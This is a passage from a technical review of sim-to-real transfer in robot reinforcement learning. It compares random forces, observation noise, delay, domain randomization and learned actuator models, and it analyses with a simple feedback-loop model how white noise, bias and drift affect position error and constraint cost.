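| Domain randomization | 13 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
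| Random forces | 18 | 17 | 1 | 4 |
| Random forces, observation noise and delay | 15 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

Without randomization, the policies succeeded in every simulated test but in fewer than a fifth of the real attempts at reaching and pushing. Adding only random forces made most real attempts succeed. This is strong evidence that noise can help, at least for a slow-moving arm with a well-fitted simulator.

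The comparison with domain randomization is less clear. The difference on reaching, 18 successes against 13, could easily be chance. The difference on pushing is too large to be chance, but the policy trained with domain randomization succeeded only 55% of the time in its own randomized simulations, while the one trained with random forces succeeded every time in its own. The domain randomization policy therefore failed on the robot partly because it hadn't learned the task well in simulation. Its training also included some observation and action noise, so the experiment didn't compare noise with randomized physics alone.

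Valassakis and colleagues conclude only that random forces did at least as well as domain randomization when tuning time was limited. They spent several days tuning domain randomization and a few hours tuning the forces, which needed no adjustment after training. Their domain randomization had 67 parameters that affect one another, so two rounds of adjustment may have left it far from its best. A team with months to spend on one robot could get a different ranking, but the result is a good reason to try random forces first if the team has only a week.

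Adding memory made most of the policies worse. With random forces, a version that received the history of observations and actions reached its goal in 2 of 21 attempts, compared with 18 for the version without memory. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that the episodes may have been too short for a policy to learn much about the physics, or that the networks needed more tuning. Two other, more elaborate methods, which try to identify the physics while the robot is running, did no better. One produced a pushing policy that was too dangerous to test fully.

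### Falls in simulation and on the robot

Falls in the sliding task are the closest measure these experiments have to a constraint cost. If each fall costs 1, the fall rate is the expected constraint cost per episode. The policy trained with random forces never fell in 50 simulated episodes with those forces switched on, but it fell in four of its seven attempts on the robot. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference. Even if the policy's true fall rate in simulation were 6% and it fell at the same rate on the robot, the probability of four or more falls in seven attempts would be less than 1 in 2,000. A safety test in the noisy simulator would have passed the policy under almost any cost limit.

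Adding observation noise and delay reduced falls on the real robot from four to one for policies without memory, and from seven to three for policies with memory. It also lowered success on reaching and pushing for the policies without memory. Valassakis and colleagues describe the resulting sliding policy as more stable but unable to reach the goal, and the policy trained with forces alone as much more aggressive. Someone choosing by success rate would pick the aggressive policy, although it dropped the puck more often. The experiment can't separate the effects of observation noise and delay because it never used one without the other.

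This combined regime was also the only one in which both kinds of policy fell about as often on the robot as in simulation. Policies without memory fell 10% of the time in simulation and 14% on the robot, and policies with memory fell 42% and 43% of the time. Each kind had only seven attempts on the robot, so the agreement may be due to chance.

### Assembling blocks with and without noise

Kataoka, Chung and colleagues tested observation noise more directly in *Bi-Manual Block Assembly via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They extended the magnetic-block task described earlier so that the two arms must join three blocks into a U. As in their earlier study, they added Gaussian noise to the blocks' poses in simulation, with a scale of 1 cm.

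They crossed this noise with a second change, which they call action interpolation. The policy issues four commands a second but the real arms take a hundred, so software has to fill in the steps between, and the arms respond with a delay. With action interpolation, the simulator reproduces both effects. Each of the four combinations made 20 attempts on the real arms:

| Noise in simulation | Action interpolation | First two blocks picked up | First two joined | Third picked up | U completed |
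|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 95% | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| No | Yes | 40% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Yes | No | 30% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| No | No | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

With interpolation on, the policies differ only in whether they were trained with noise. The policy trained with noise completed the full assembly in 10 of 20 attempts, compared with 2 of 20 for the policy trained without it. Much of the benefit came in picking up the first two blocks, which the policy trained with noise did in 19 attempts and the other policy did in 8. This makes sense because the blocks are only 3 cm wide, so a tracking error of 1 cm can easily spoil a grasp.

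Without interpolation, training with noise still helped the arms pick up the first blocks, but neither policy completed the U. The delay makes every movement late, and learning to tolerate random position errors does not teach a policy to act earlier.

Training with noise, the policy took about 1.8 times as long to reach 90% success in simulation. In the earlier study, noise and the other changes together had slowed training more than sixfold. If the two tasks are comparable, most of that slowdown came from the other changes.

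The experiment tested only one noise size on the robot, so it doesn't show whether 5 mm would have worked better than 1 cm. The success rate also doesn't separate dangerous failures from safe ones, because an operator stopped any attempt that became unsafe and recorded it as a failure, just like an attempt that never completed the U. Noise may have reduced the number of unsafe movements, but Kataoka and colleagues don't report how many there were.

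### Random forces on legged robots

Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues applied random forces to walking robots in *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization* (2022). They added a second disturbance, an actuation offset that stays the same throughout an episode. *HiLo* (2025), which uses the method to train a humanoid, gives the formula for the torque τ̃ₜ that reaches the motors:

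τ̃ₜ = τₜ + (1 − m)·τₜᴿᶠᴵ + m·τᴿᴬᴼ

The simulator draws m, either 0 or 1, at the start of each episode. When m = 0, it adds a new random torque τₜᴿᶠᴵ at every step, uniform between −α and +α times the motor's torque limit. When m = 1, it adds the constant offset τᴿᴬᴼ instead. Half of the parallel environments get the random torque and half get the constant offset.

Policies trained this way walked on two real quadrupeds, ANYmal C and Unitree A1, including over uneven ground outdoors. Campanaro and colleagues also found that the offset made policies more robust to changes in the robot's mass than per-step forces alone did. That fits the drone example, where a wrong mass caused a steady error. The hardware tests show that the combination is enough for transfer, but not how much the per-step forces contributed.

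*HiLo* reports that a larger α makes the policy more robust but its actions less smooth, so the motors have trouble following them. It also reports that the random torques don't reproduce the slower response of the leg motors under heavy load.

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of training TOCABI, a 180 cm humanoid weighing about 100 kg. The first was domain randomization, which included observation noise. The second was Campanaro and colleagues' method, with a randomized motor constant in place of the torque offset. The third, Cha and colleagues' own method, disturbs the joints with the output of a small neural network whose random weights change only between episodes. Unlike white noise, the disturbance is therefore always the same for a given state within an episode.

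On the laboratory floor, policies trained with all three methods followed speed commands about equally well. On a soft gym mat 6 cm thick, every policy trained with domain randomization fell. Some policies trained with random forces crossed the mat, while others failed or veered badly off course. All the policies trained with the network's disturbances succeeded. In one simulated test, however, domain randomization had a higher success rate than random forces (94% versus 82%).

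The mat result favours errors that depend on the state, but it doesn't isolate the effect of white noise, because the three methods also varied different physical parameters. The policies trained with random forces and those trained with the network's disturbances were trained without observation noise, and they still worked on the real robot. This may be partly because Cha and colleagues trained every policy with a gradient penalty, which discourages sharp reactions to small changes in the input. Bishop showed that input noise acts like such a penalty, so adding the noise as well may have been unnecessary.

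### White noise without the slower errors

Plozza, Apostol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing*, came closer to isolating one type of noise. Their robot, a modified Unitree Go1, uses depth cameras to build a map of the ground, and its policy takes as input the height at 77 points around the body. In simulation, they added fresh Gaussian noise to each height at every step. They also shifted the whole map by a random amount in three dimensions, drawing a new shift every 7 seconds, to imitate the drift that builds up when the robot misjudges its own movement.

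They trained one policy without the shift, leaving only the per-step white noise on the heights. Its reward in simulation was only slightly lower than the full version's, but on the robot it was worse at climbing over a wooden step, even with the better of two position-tracking systems. White noise alone was not enough, and the simulated reward gave little indication of the problem. They didn't test the shift without the white noise, so how much the white noise helped is unknown.

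Another of their policies, trained with less domain randomization, earned the highest reward in simulation because its simulated task was easier, but it did poorly on the real step. Scoring each policy under its own training conditions can therefore rank them in the wrong order.

Two other recent noise sweeps give less evidence about transfer. *Humanoid Whole-Body Locomotion on Narrow Terrain via Dynamic Balance and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varies the scale of the action noise and finds that both too little and too much make the robot unstable. The pattern resembles the Khepera results, but the sweep was run only in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) adds increasing Gaussian noise to the joint readings of an already trained policy and compares the resulting gait with the gait when those readings are set to zero. This tests how much the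 policy depends on its joint sensors, not the effect of training with noise. When the policy ran on a small real quadruped, the servos behaved very differently from the motor model used in training.

### Fitting the noise to the robot

Instead of choosing a noise level by hand, researchers can learn the errors from the robot's own data. Desai, Karnan and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation*, do this by changing the actions inside the simulator. Their method repeats four steps:

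1. Run the current policy on the real robot and train a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action.
2. Train a second model on simulator data to work out which action would take the simulator from one given state to another.
3. Whenever the policy chooses an action in simulation, predict where the real robot would have gone, and replace the action with the one that takes the simulator there.
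4. Train the policy in the altered simulator.

An older version, Grounded Action Transformation, predicts one next state for each action. Desai and colleagues predict a Gaussian distribution and draw the next state from it. The effect is like adding action noise, except that the noise's average and spread come from data and can vary by state. The average corrects steady differences such as a wrong mass, while the spread represents the randomness.

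The effect appears on a small grid where an agent has to walk around a cliff. The older version doesn't account for the agent's steps sometimes going astray, so the agent always takes the shortest path, right along the edge. With the new version, the agent learns as if it were training in the random environment and gets more reward at every intermediate noise level. As in the robot-and-line example, noise gives the policy a reason to keep a safety margin.

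Desai and colleagues also compared their method with an action-noise envelope, meaning Gaussian noise of a hand-picked size added to the actions during training. Both the training and target environments were simulators. The target had Gaussian noise added to the actions, and was either a pendulum ten times heavier than in training or a running robot whose mass was unchanged or 43% greater. The envelope worked well only at particular noise levels in the target, and on the running robot it did poorly when the target was less noisy. Their fitted noise held up better as the target became noisier. But it used data from the target, which the envelope didn't, and the researchers say the comparison isn't perfectly fair.

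The hardware tests covered only the two grounding methods, using a small NAO humanoid walking on artificial turf over foam. After two rounds of fitting and training, the older method's policy fell in all ten walks and the new method's policy fell in one. Their average speeds were almost the same, at 18.5 and 18.0 cm/s. On flat ground, the two methods had produced very similar policies.

The two methods differ mainly in whether the fitted model includes randomness, so this is close to a test of noise alone, with falls as the measured outcome. But the noise was estimated from the robot itself, so the result provides little evidence about generic Gaussian noise with a guessed σ.

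### A claim of transfer in precision assembly

Lian, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Hierarchical Policy Learning for High-Precision Cylindrical Assembly under Tight Tolerances*, make a direct claim that performance under Gaussian noise shows readiness for the real world. Their robot fits a cylinder 169.9 mm across into a hole of 170 mm, guided by a pair of cameras. The controller learns first from human demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning. In simulation, they added Gaussian noise to everything it observes and recorded how often it succeeded as training went on:

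| σ | First 400 training episodes | Last 400 of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.698 | 0.987 |
| 0.02 | 0.385 | 0.974 |
| 0.05 | 0.197 | 0.867 |
| 0.1 | 0.156 | 0.620 |
| 0.2 | 0.099 | 0.328 |

A little noise mostly slowed learning. At σ = 0.1, the controller still failed in more than a third of the last 400 episodes. Lian and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it is robust and transfers well, pointing out that noise of 0.1 already matches the 0.1 mm gap between the parts.

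That comparison treats σ as a length in millimetres, although the same σ also applies to the angles. If σ is in millimetres, the camera's specification gives some idea of which rows matter, although it states an accuracy and not a standard deviation. The stated accuracy is 12 µm plus 12 µm per metre of distance, or 0.036 mm at 2 m and 0.132 mm at 10 m. The simulated success rate drops from above 0.9 to below 0.62 over roughly that range of σ, so the noise could be harmless or a serious problem depending on how far away the cameras are.

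The real robot succeeded in all 20 attempts, but the policy had first been trained for 100 more iterations on the real system, so this was not zero-shot transfer. The extra training may have corrected errors that simulation had missed. Lian and colleagues also didn't use the robot to compare policies trained with and without noise, so the 20 successes don't show that noise helped. They acknowledge that they haven't tested the system with noisy sensors or real visual disturbances, and that simulated Gaussian noise doesn't fully represent real errors.

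A policy can also succeed on every attempt and still have a high constraint cost. In Lian and colleagues' procedure, software checks whether each move would make the parts collide. If it finds a risk, it issues a warning and cancels the move, and the policy tries again. The attempt fails only after more than 20 warnings in a row, so an attempt with 15 warnings can succeed, even though its constraint cost would be 15 if each warning added 1. Lian and colleagues write that the collision check makes mistakes and that emergency stops are frequent, but they don't say how many stops occurred in the 20 successful attempts. When As and colleagues tested *SPiDR* on real robots, they did measure constraint cost, but that method does more than add noise.

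## What parts of the sim-to-real gap does white noise leave out?

White noise averages out over many steps, but most differences between a simulator and a robot don't. A weak motor, for example, is weak at every step.

*Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) sorts the differences between simulation and reality by whether they arise in the motors and the robot's dynamics, in the sensors, or in contact with the ground. Sorting them by how they vary over time is more useful for judging noise as a stand-in, because a feedback controller responds very differently to fast and slow errors.

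### The line example as a feedback loop

Let x be the robot's position error in the line example (eₜ earlier). At each step, the robot reads x with a sensor error η and moves back by a fraction k of the reading. The motors add an error ξ of their own. The next position error is then

x′ = x − k(x + η) + ξ = (1−k)x − kη + ξ

Suppose first that η and ξ are white noise with standard deviations σₒ and σₐ. They are independent of x and of each other, so their variances add. If V is the variance of x, the next variance is (1−k)²V + k²σₒ² + σₐ². For any k between 0 and 2, this settles at

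V = (k²σₒ² + σₐ²) / (1 − (1−k)²)

A robot that corrects a fifth of its error at each step has k = 0.2, which makes the denominator 0.36. Sensor noise of 1 cm gives V = 0.04/0.36 = 0.11, so the position has a standard deviation of only 0.33 cm. Motor noise of 1 cm per step gives V = 1/0.36 = 2.78, which is a standard deviation of 1.67 cm.

If the sensor instead always reads b too high, the robot settles where x = (1−k)x − kb, which gives x = −b. A sensor that overstates the distance from the line by 1 cm leaves the robot 1 cm too close to it, whatever the value of k. A constant motor error c gives x = c/k, so a constant push of 1 cm per step moves the robot 5 cm when k = 0.2. At this k, a constant error in either the sensor or the motor has three times the effect of white noise of the same size.

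A policy with memory could learn to remove the constant motor error by detecting that its corrections always fall short on the same side. Training with white noise doesn't reward learning this, because there is never a steady error to remove. Training with DeXtreme's per-episode noise does. A policy can't remove sensor bias by the same method.

### Drift

Many errors change over time but are not independent from one step to the next. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Zhao, Peña Queralta and Westerlund, 2020) notes that the physical parameters of a single robot can vary significantly with temperature, humidity, positioning and wear. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (Schneider, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), the behaviour of an arm driven by air-filled artificial muscles changed slowly as the tendons stretched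 and the 3D-printed parts deformed.

The loop shows how slow an error has to be before it acts like a bias. If successive errors have correlation ρ, the variance V is larger than for white noise by a factor of (1 + (1−k)ρ)/(1 − (1−k)ρ). At k = 0.2, an error with a standard deviation of 1 cm has these effects:

| Correlation between successive errors | Position error from the sensor | Position error from the motor |
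|---|---|---|
| 0 (white noise) | 0.33 cm | 1.67 cm |
| 0.5 | 0.51 cm | 2.55 cm |
| 0.9 | 0.83 cm | 4.13 cm |
| 0.99 | 0.98 cm | 4.89 cm |
| 1 (constant) | 1.00 cm | 5.00 cm |

With a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive steps, an error halves in about seven steps, or 0.13 seconds for a controller that runs 50 times a second. Even an error this short-lived is closer to a bias than to white noise, so drift over minutes or hours is in practice a bias.

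### Delay and dropped readings

A delayed position reading is wrong by the distance the robot has moved in the meantime. At 0.5 m/s, a 20 ms delay causes a 1 cm error, always in the direction opposite to the motion, and the error disappears when the robot stands still. The error from white noise doesn't depend on the robot's speed or direction.

Delay can also make this loop unstable, whereas additive white noise leaves V finite however large σₒ and σₐ are. If the robot acts on a reading that is d steps old, the error dies away only while k < 2·cos(πd/(2d+1)). At k = 0.2, the error still dies away with a delay of seven steps, but with eight the robot swings back and forth across its target, farther each time, even without noise.

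Training with noise can still change how much delay a policy tolerates, by changing k. With motor noise alone, V is smallest at k = 1, where a single step of delay keeps the robot oscillating indefinitely. With sensor noise, a smaller k works better, and at k = 0.1 the robot tolerates 15 steps. Observation noise may protect against delay by accident, though it wasn't enough for Kataoka and colleagues' robot arms, which never completed the U without a simulated delay.

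White noise is a fair substitute for dropped readings if they are rare and independent. Suppose the robot skips its correction whenever a reading is missing. Losing 20% of readings at random then raises the motor noise's contribution to V by a quarter, the same effect as simulating 12% more motor noise. But if a long outage removes 25 readings in a row, the motor errors add up uncorrected, and the standard deviation of the position error rises from 1.67σₐ to 5.3σₐ.

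### Friction, backlash and saturation

Friction always opposes motion, and static friction keeps small commands from moving the robot at all. If the robot doesn't move for commands under 0.2 cm, then at k = 0.2 it stops correcting once it is within 1 cm of its target. Action noise in simulation can hide this problem by sometimes pushing a small command over the threshold. The real robot may then stick where the simulated one kept moving, much like the Khepera that needed noise to drive towards the lamp.

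Backlash is slack between gears. When a motor reverses, it has to turn through the slack before the joint moves, so the response depends on which way the motor was turning before. Independent noise can't reproduce this dependence on the past. In *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026), Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues add that friction and backlash vary with the load, the robot's pose and its motion, so one standard deviation per motor won't describe them well.

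Saturation means that a motor delivers less than the policy asks for. Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, model it with a torque limit that falls as the motor speeds up:

τ ≤ τ_max·(1 − q̇/q̇_max)

Here τ is the torque, q̇ is the joint's speed in the direction of the torque, and q̇_max is its top speed. At half the top speed, the motor can deliver only half its maximum torque. It carries out small commands exactly but always falls short of large ones. In the line example, a robot that starts 10 cm off target with k = 0.2 would normally be 3.3 cm off after five steps. If it can move at most 0.5 cm per step, it is still 7.5 cm off.

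Limited braking matters most near a boundary. *KlaskTron* (Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that plays KLASK, a table game in which players move their pieces with magnets under the board. A piece moving at 0.5 m/s takes 77 ms and 2 cm to stop. If the simulated motors brake instantly, a policy can learn to drive at full speed to within 1 cm of a boundary, and the real piece will overrun the boundary every time.

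### Wrong mass and motor strength

A wrong mass in the simulator has the same effect as an error in the motor torque that depends on what the robot is doing. For a sliding block whose real mass is m + Δm, Newton's law gives (m + Δm)a = F, or m·a = F − Δm·a. A simulator that uses mass m would match the real block if it also applied an extra force of −Δm·a. This force is zero at constant speed, and its size grows with acceleration.

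Cha and colleagues derive the same result for a whole robot. They show that errors in masses, friction, contact and actuators all act like an additional joint torque τ(s) that depends on the robot's state. Domain randomization produces such torques, but only those that the simulator's own equations can express. They note that a simplified actuator model leaves out effects such as gear hysteresis and motor torque that varies with position.

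They tested this in simulation by adding springs to the humanoid's joints, which none of the training methods had included. The command was to walk at 0.8 m/s, and the robot's average speeds, in m/s, were:

| Training method | Normal joints | More damping and friction | Added springs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Random forces and motor strength | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
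| State-dependent disturbances | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Training with random forces prepared the policy well for extra damping and friction but hardly at all for springs. State-dependent disturbances worked better, although both methods limited the disturbance to 50 Nm per joint, which suggests that the improvement came from the state dependence. The best policy still walked at less than half the commanded speed, so random state-dependent errors only partly substitute for the errors the policy will actually face.

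### When noise leaves the best policy unchanged

Classical control theory describes a setting in which additive noise doesn't change the best policy at all. The dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic and the controller sees the full state. In the line example, let the robot move by u, so that x′ = x + u + ξ, and charge it qx² + ru² at each step. Under the best policy, the expected future cost has the form px² plus a constant, where p depends on q and r. The robot therefore chooses u to minimise

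ru² + p·E[(x + u + ξ)²] = ru² + p(x + u)² + pσₐ²

The noise contributes only the last term, which is the same for every u. More noise therefore increases the total, but the best action is still u = −(p/(r + p))·x, the same as without noise.

This property is called certainty equivalence, and it also holds with noisy sensors. In *Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström describe the noisy case as linear feedback combined with state estimation. The controller makes its best estimate of the state and applies the same gain as before, so the noise affects only the estimate.

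With r = 0, movement has no penalty, the best gain on the estimate is 1, and the best estimate is a fixed fraction of the latest reading. That fraction is the k of the feedback loop. It depends only on the ratio of the two noise levels, so doubling both leaves the best policy unchanged. When σₒ is about 4.5 times σₐ, the best k is 0.2. Doubling σₒ alone lowers the best k to 0.11, and a constant motor error then moves the robot by 9.5 times the size of the error instead of five times. More observation noise in training can therefore make a policy handle a steady push worse.

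Noise that scales with the action or the state does change the gain. If the motor delivers (1 + δ)u, where δ is random with mean zero and variance s², the expected cost includes an extra term, ps²u², which penalizes large actions. With q = r = 1, the best gain is 0.62 without noise and 0.55 with s = 0.5. If the noise instead multiplies the state, giving x′ = (1 + δ)x + u, the best gain rises to 0.69. Randomizing motor strength is closer to multiplicative noise than to additive noise, so it can change the learned policy in ways that additive noise can't.

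### Doyle's counterexample

Designing for Gaussian noise doesn't guarantee that a controller will tolerate a wrong model. When the controller sees the full state, the optimal linear controller does have such a guarantee. According to Bernhardsson and Åström, it stays stable if the motor is anywhere from half as strong as expected to arbitrarily stronger. Researchers had wondered whether any guarantee survives when the controller has to estimate the state from noisy readings. The entire abstract of Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, reads "There are none." (LQG stands for linear dynamics, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise.)

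His proof is an example with two state variables. The controller measures one of them with noise, and a random disturbance acts equally on both. The controller is optimal for this problem. With the cost weight and both noise intensities set to 1, his formulas give instability if the motor is more than 5.6% stronger than the model. Redesigning the controller for a disturbance intensity of 100 reduces that tolerance to 1.9%, so designing for more noise makes the controller more fragile in this example.

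The tolerance depends heavily on where the noise enters. If the disturbance in Doyle's example acts only through the motor command, as action noise does, the same calculation gives a tolerance of 8% at intensity 1 and 35% at intensity 100. Doyle suggested that designers might improve robustness by adding certain fictitious noises. Action noise can therefore increase tolerance to a wrong motor strength, but designers still have to test that tolerance for each system.

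### Constraints and nonlinearity

Certainty equivalence assumes a quadratic cost, but the cost in safe reinforcement learning jumps from 0 to 1 at a line. Under such a constraint, additive noise does change the best policy, and the robot stays farther from the line, like Desai and colleagues' agent at the cliff edge.

The extra distance the robot keeps from the line also protects against other errors, but its size depends on the simulated noise. With 1 cm of white sensor noise and k = 0.2, a distance of 0.65 cm is enough that the robot is over the line in at most 2.5% of steps. A sensor bias of 1 cm in the wrong direction would put the robot over the line even without noise.

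Nonlinear dynamics weaken the analogy further. Near contacts or actuator limits, noise can make one action better than another, as it did with the narrow gap and the detour. Certainty equivalence is therefore most useful as a guide to tasks such as balancing, where a robot stays close to one pose and its dynamics are nearly linear. A policy probably learns little from additive action noise in these tasks.

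### Five disturbances on a cart-pole

In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) compared white noise with errors that follow other patterns over time. They used safe-control-gym's cart-pole, where the policy also has to keep the cart centred. They trained four algorithms without disturbances. PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC) are standard algorithms, while RARL trains against one adversary and RAP against a population of them.

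They then tested the policies with five disturbances:

- white noise
- a step, which starts early in the episode and stays on
- an impulse, which lasts two time steps
- a sawtooth wave, which rises steadily and then drops at once
- a triangle wave, which rises and falls at the same rate.

Glossop and colleagues applied each disturbance to the observations, the action (a force on the cart) or the dynamics (a force on the top of the pole). They scored each step as exp(−J), where J is a quadratic penalty for deviating from the target state and for using force, so a perfect step scores 1. They then averaged the score over 25 episodes of up to 250 steps.

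All four algorithms coped well with white noise on the observations or actions. White noise on the pole lowered the score roughly in proportion to the size of the noise. Step disturbances did much more damage, and even small ones often caused a large drop, though PPO's score stayed almost ideal with steps of up to 5 N in the action. With a sawtooth or triangle wave on the observations, every algorithm's score soon fell to zero. Even a very large impulse on the observations did almost no harm, presumably because it affects only two readings and the cart doesn't move far in that time.

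These results match what we would expect from the feedback loop. A step is a bias, and a slow wave is close to one, so both should do more harm than white noise. The adversarial algorithms had no consistent advantage over PPO, even though they are designed to be robust.

Glossop and colleagues also trained PPO and RAP with several levels of white noise and tested each policy at several levels. Training without noise nearly always gave the best results, even in noisy tests. Heavy noise on the pole during training helped slightly when the test noise was also heavy. The level of action noise in training made little difference, which is roughly what certainty equivalence predicts for a balancing task, but the score collapsed at certain high training levels. Training with noise on the observations reduced the score to nearly zero. With noise on the pole, training PPO for up to twice as many steps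 didn't help.

The collapse under observation noise is hard to reconcile with the success of robot hands and arms trained with such noise. The noise levels may have been too high for this task. The tests also used only white noise, which the policies trained without noise already handled, so the tests couldn't show whether training with noise helps against a real robot's other errors.

A supplementary experiment compared noise with wrong physical parameters. It measured the root-mean-square error from the target, so lower is better:

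| Test | PPO | PPO with the widest domain randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged cart-pole | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Noise on observations and actions | 2.53 | 0.35 |
| All masses and lengths 1.5 times larger | 17.27 | 0.18 |
| Random taps on the pole | 20.58 | 1.51 |

Ordinary PPO did far worse with wrong parameters than with noise. Training against an adversary that disturbed the actions didn't fix this. In a separate set of runs with the larger masses and lengths, one such method, RAP, had an error between 16.9 and 17.6, compared with 17.6 for PPO. Domain randomization helped with both noise and wrong parameters on the cart-pole, but it had no clear advantage on a simulated drone. The error measure also behaves oddly, as PPO scored better with parameters eight times too large (6.88) than with parameters 1.5 times too large.

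These figures don't measure constraint cost. A policy that wobbles constantly but stays inside a boundary can have both a lower score and a lower constraint cost than one that is usually still but sometimes crosses it. Glossop and colleagues also divide each episode's score by its length, so an episode that ends early isn't penalized for the missing steps.

### Measured actuator models and learned residuals

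Several recent projects have replaced guessed disturbances with actuator behaviour measured on the robot. Kovalev and colleagues send commands to a real motor, record how the joint moves, and adjust the simulated motor to match. They make the adjustments with a differentiable simulator, which calculates how each parameter affects the simulated movement. For one motor, a model trained on a test stand had an average position error of 14.20 mrad (0.8 degrees). A model with three fitted parameters reduced this to 8.73 mrad, and a small neural network to 7.54 mrad.

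They then fitted the inertia, friction and damping of the motors in miniPi, a small walking robot. They trained one policy with these values and another with the simulator's defaults, both without domain randomization. In ten 7-second runs on the real robot, the default policy travelled 1.12 m on average and turned 109 degrees off course. The policy trained with the fitted values travelled 1.64 m and turned 27 degrees off course. Fitting three constants thus removed most of a steady error in heading, but the comparison is with an uncalibrated simulator, so it doesn't show what training with noise would have achieved.

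Ramachandran and colleagues compared their actuator model with domain randomization. They recorded 12.5 minutes of movement on the KLASK robot and trained a network to predict the next velocity from the last ten time steps of commands and velocities. This 0.2-second history lets the network learn delays, and the recorded movements include the motors' limits. The network's typical error was 0.013 m/s. Policies trained with this model worked on the real robot without domain randomization. Policies trained with idealized motors and domain randomization failed immediately because they sent commands the hardware couldn't follow. The paper doesn't report success counts for this comparison, and the outcome may depend on how well the researchers tuned the randomization.

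The magnetically driven piece still lags by about 0.4 cm when it changes direction, and the robot's attacking shots missed by 0.5 to 1.5 cm against human players. Ramachandran and colleagues attribute those misses to the policy and the camera tracking, which an actuator model can't correct.

A learned residual adds a correction to the simulator's motor model. Fey and colleagues used one for a robot arm mounted on a four-legged robot. The arm's gears have friction, lag and hysteresis, and the usual randomization wasn't enough for athletic movements such as throwing. Their network takes the last 100 ms of position and velocity errors and outputs a corrective torque. With the correction, simulated throwing distances matched real ones more closely than with the standard alternatives, and the real throws were better. They used no randomization for the arm's joints but kept it for the legs and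 the terrain. To help measure the gap, they collected part of the training data by sending the real arm Gaussian noise as commands.

*Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) uses much smaller correction networks, one per joint, with layers of eight and four units. The networks are only for errors that can't be fixed by changing the simulator's parameters or the policy's target positions, such as torque saturation and complex friction.

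Artificial muscles are especially hard to simulate because their response is strongly nonlinear and depends on their history. Schneider and colleagues recorded 1.4 hours of movement from their four-joint arm and trained a network to produce torques that reproduce the measured positions. After one second of simulation, this network's position error was 32% lower than that of the same network trained to match calculated torques. Policies trained in this simulator transferred to the real arm without further training for reaching, catching a ball in a cup and returning table tennis balls. For reaching, 33 minutes of data were enough.

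Their method still includes randomness, because they train five networks on the same data and pick one at random at each simulation step. The networks' predictions differ more where data are scarce, so the policy experiences the most variation where the model's predictions are least certain, unlike with Gaussian noise of fixed σ. This variation was most useful with small datasets.

A robot whose behaviour keeps changing has to be measured more than once. Schneider and colleagues regularly have to collect new data and retrain the networks because the tendons stretch and parts wear.

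## How should constraint cost change as noise grows?

If the policy stays the same, its constraint cost should be close to zero while the noise is small. It should then climb steeply once typical position errors reach about half the safety margin, and level off when the noise is so large that the margin hardly matters. If the policy is retrained at every noise level, the cost should instead stay at the limit while the reward falls. Both predictions follow from the robot-and-line example.

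### The curve for a fixed policy

The robot tries to stay a distance m from the line for 1,000 steps, and each step over the line costs 1. Suppose that its position error is Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. On any one step, the robot is over the line with probability Q(m/σ), where Q(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds z. The expected constraint cost is therefore

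C(σ) = 1,000 × Q(m/σ)

This holds even if the errors are not independent from step to step, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

Here σ is the error in the robot's position, not in its sensor reading. In the feedback loop from the previous section, with k = 0.2, a position error of 2 cm could come from 6 cm of white sensor noise or 1.2 cm of white motor noise.

A policy that just meets the limit of 25 at σ = 2 cm needs Q(m/2) = 0.025, which gives m = 1.96 × 2 = 3.92 cm. If the noise then changes but the policy doesn't, the cost becomes:

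| Position error σ | Margin divided by σ | Chance of being over the line, per step | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 3.92 | 0.004% | 0.04 |
| 2 cm | 1.96 | 2.5% | 25 |
| 3 cm | 1.31 | 9.6% | 96 |
| 4 cm | 0.98 | 16.4% | 164 |
| 8 cm | 0.49 | 31.2% | 312 |

The curve starts flat because a Gaussian has very little probability far from its mean. With 1 cm of noise, the line is almost four standard deviations away. Doubling the noise to 2 cm multiplies the cost by more than 500, while doubling it from 4 to 8 cm less than doubles the cost. The curve is steepest at σ = m/√2, or 2.8 cm, where each extra millimetre of noise adds seven or eight unsafe steps. The cost never exceeds 500, because with very large noise the robot is about equally likely to be on either side of the line.

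The cost of a policy that just meets its limit already rises steeply with noise. If the real position error is 2.2 cm instead of 2 cm, the cost rises from 25 to 37, so underestimating the noise by a tenth puts the robot about 50% over the limit.

Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, build the same calculation into a planner for simulated robots. The planner predicts many possible outcomes of a plan, fits a Gaussian to the predicted states at each step, and computes the probability that the robot is in a forbidden region. It heavily penalizes any plan for which this probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Using a Gaussian makes the calculation fast, but in one test, where they add Gaussian noise to a running robot's actions, they note that the resulting errors in its state are not Gaussian. The table's exact values therefore apply only to simple systems like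 the line example, although the flat start and steep middle should be more general.

### Adding a bias to the noise

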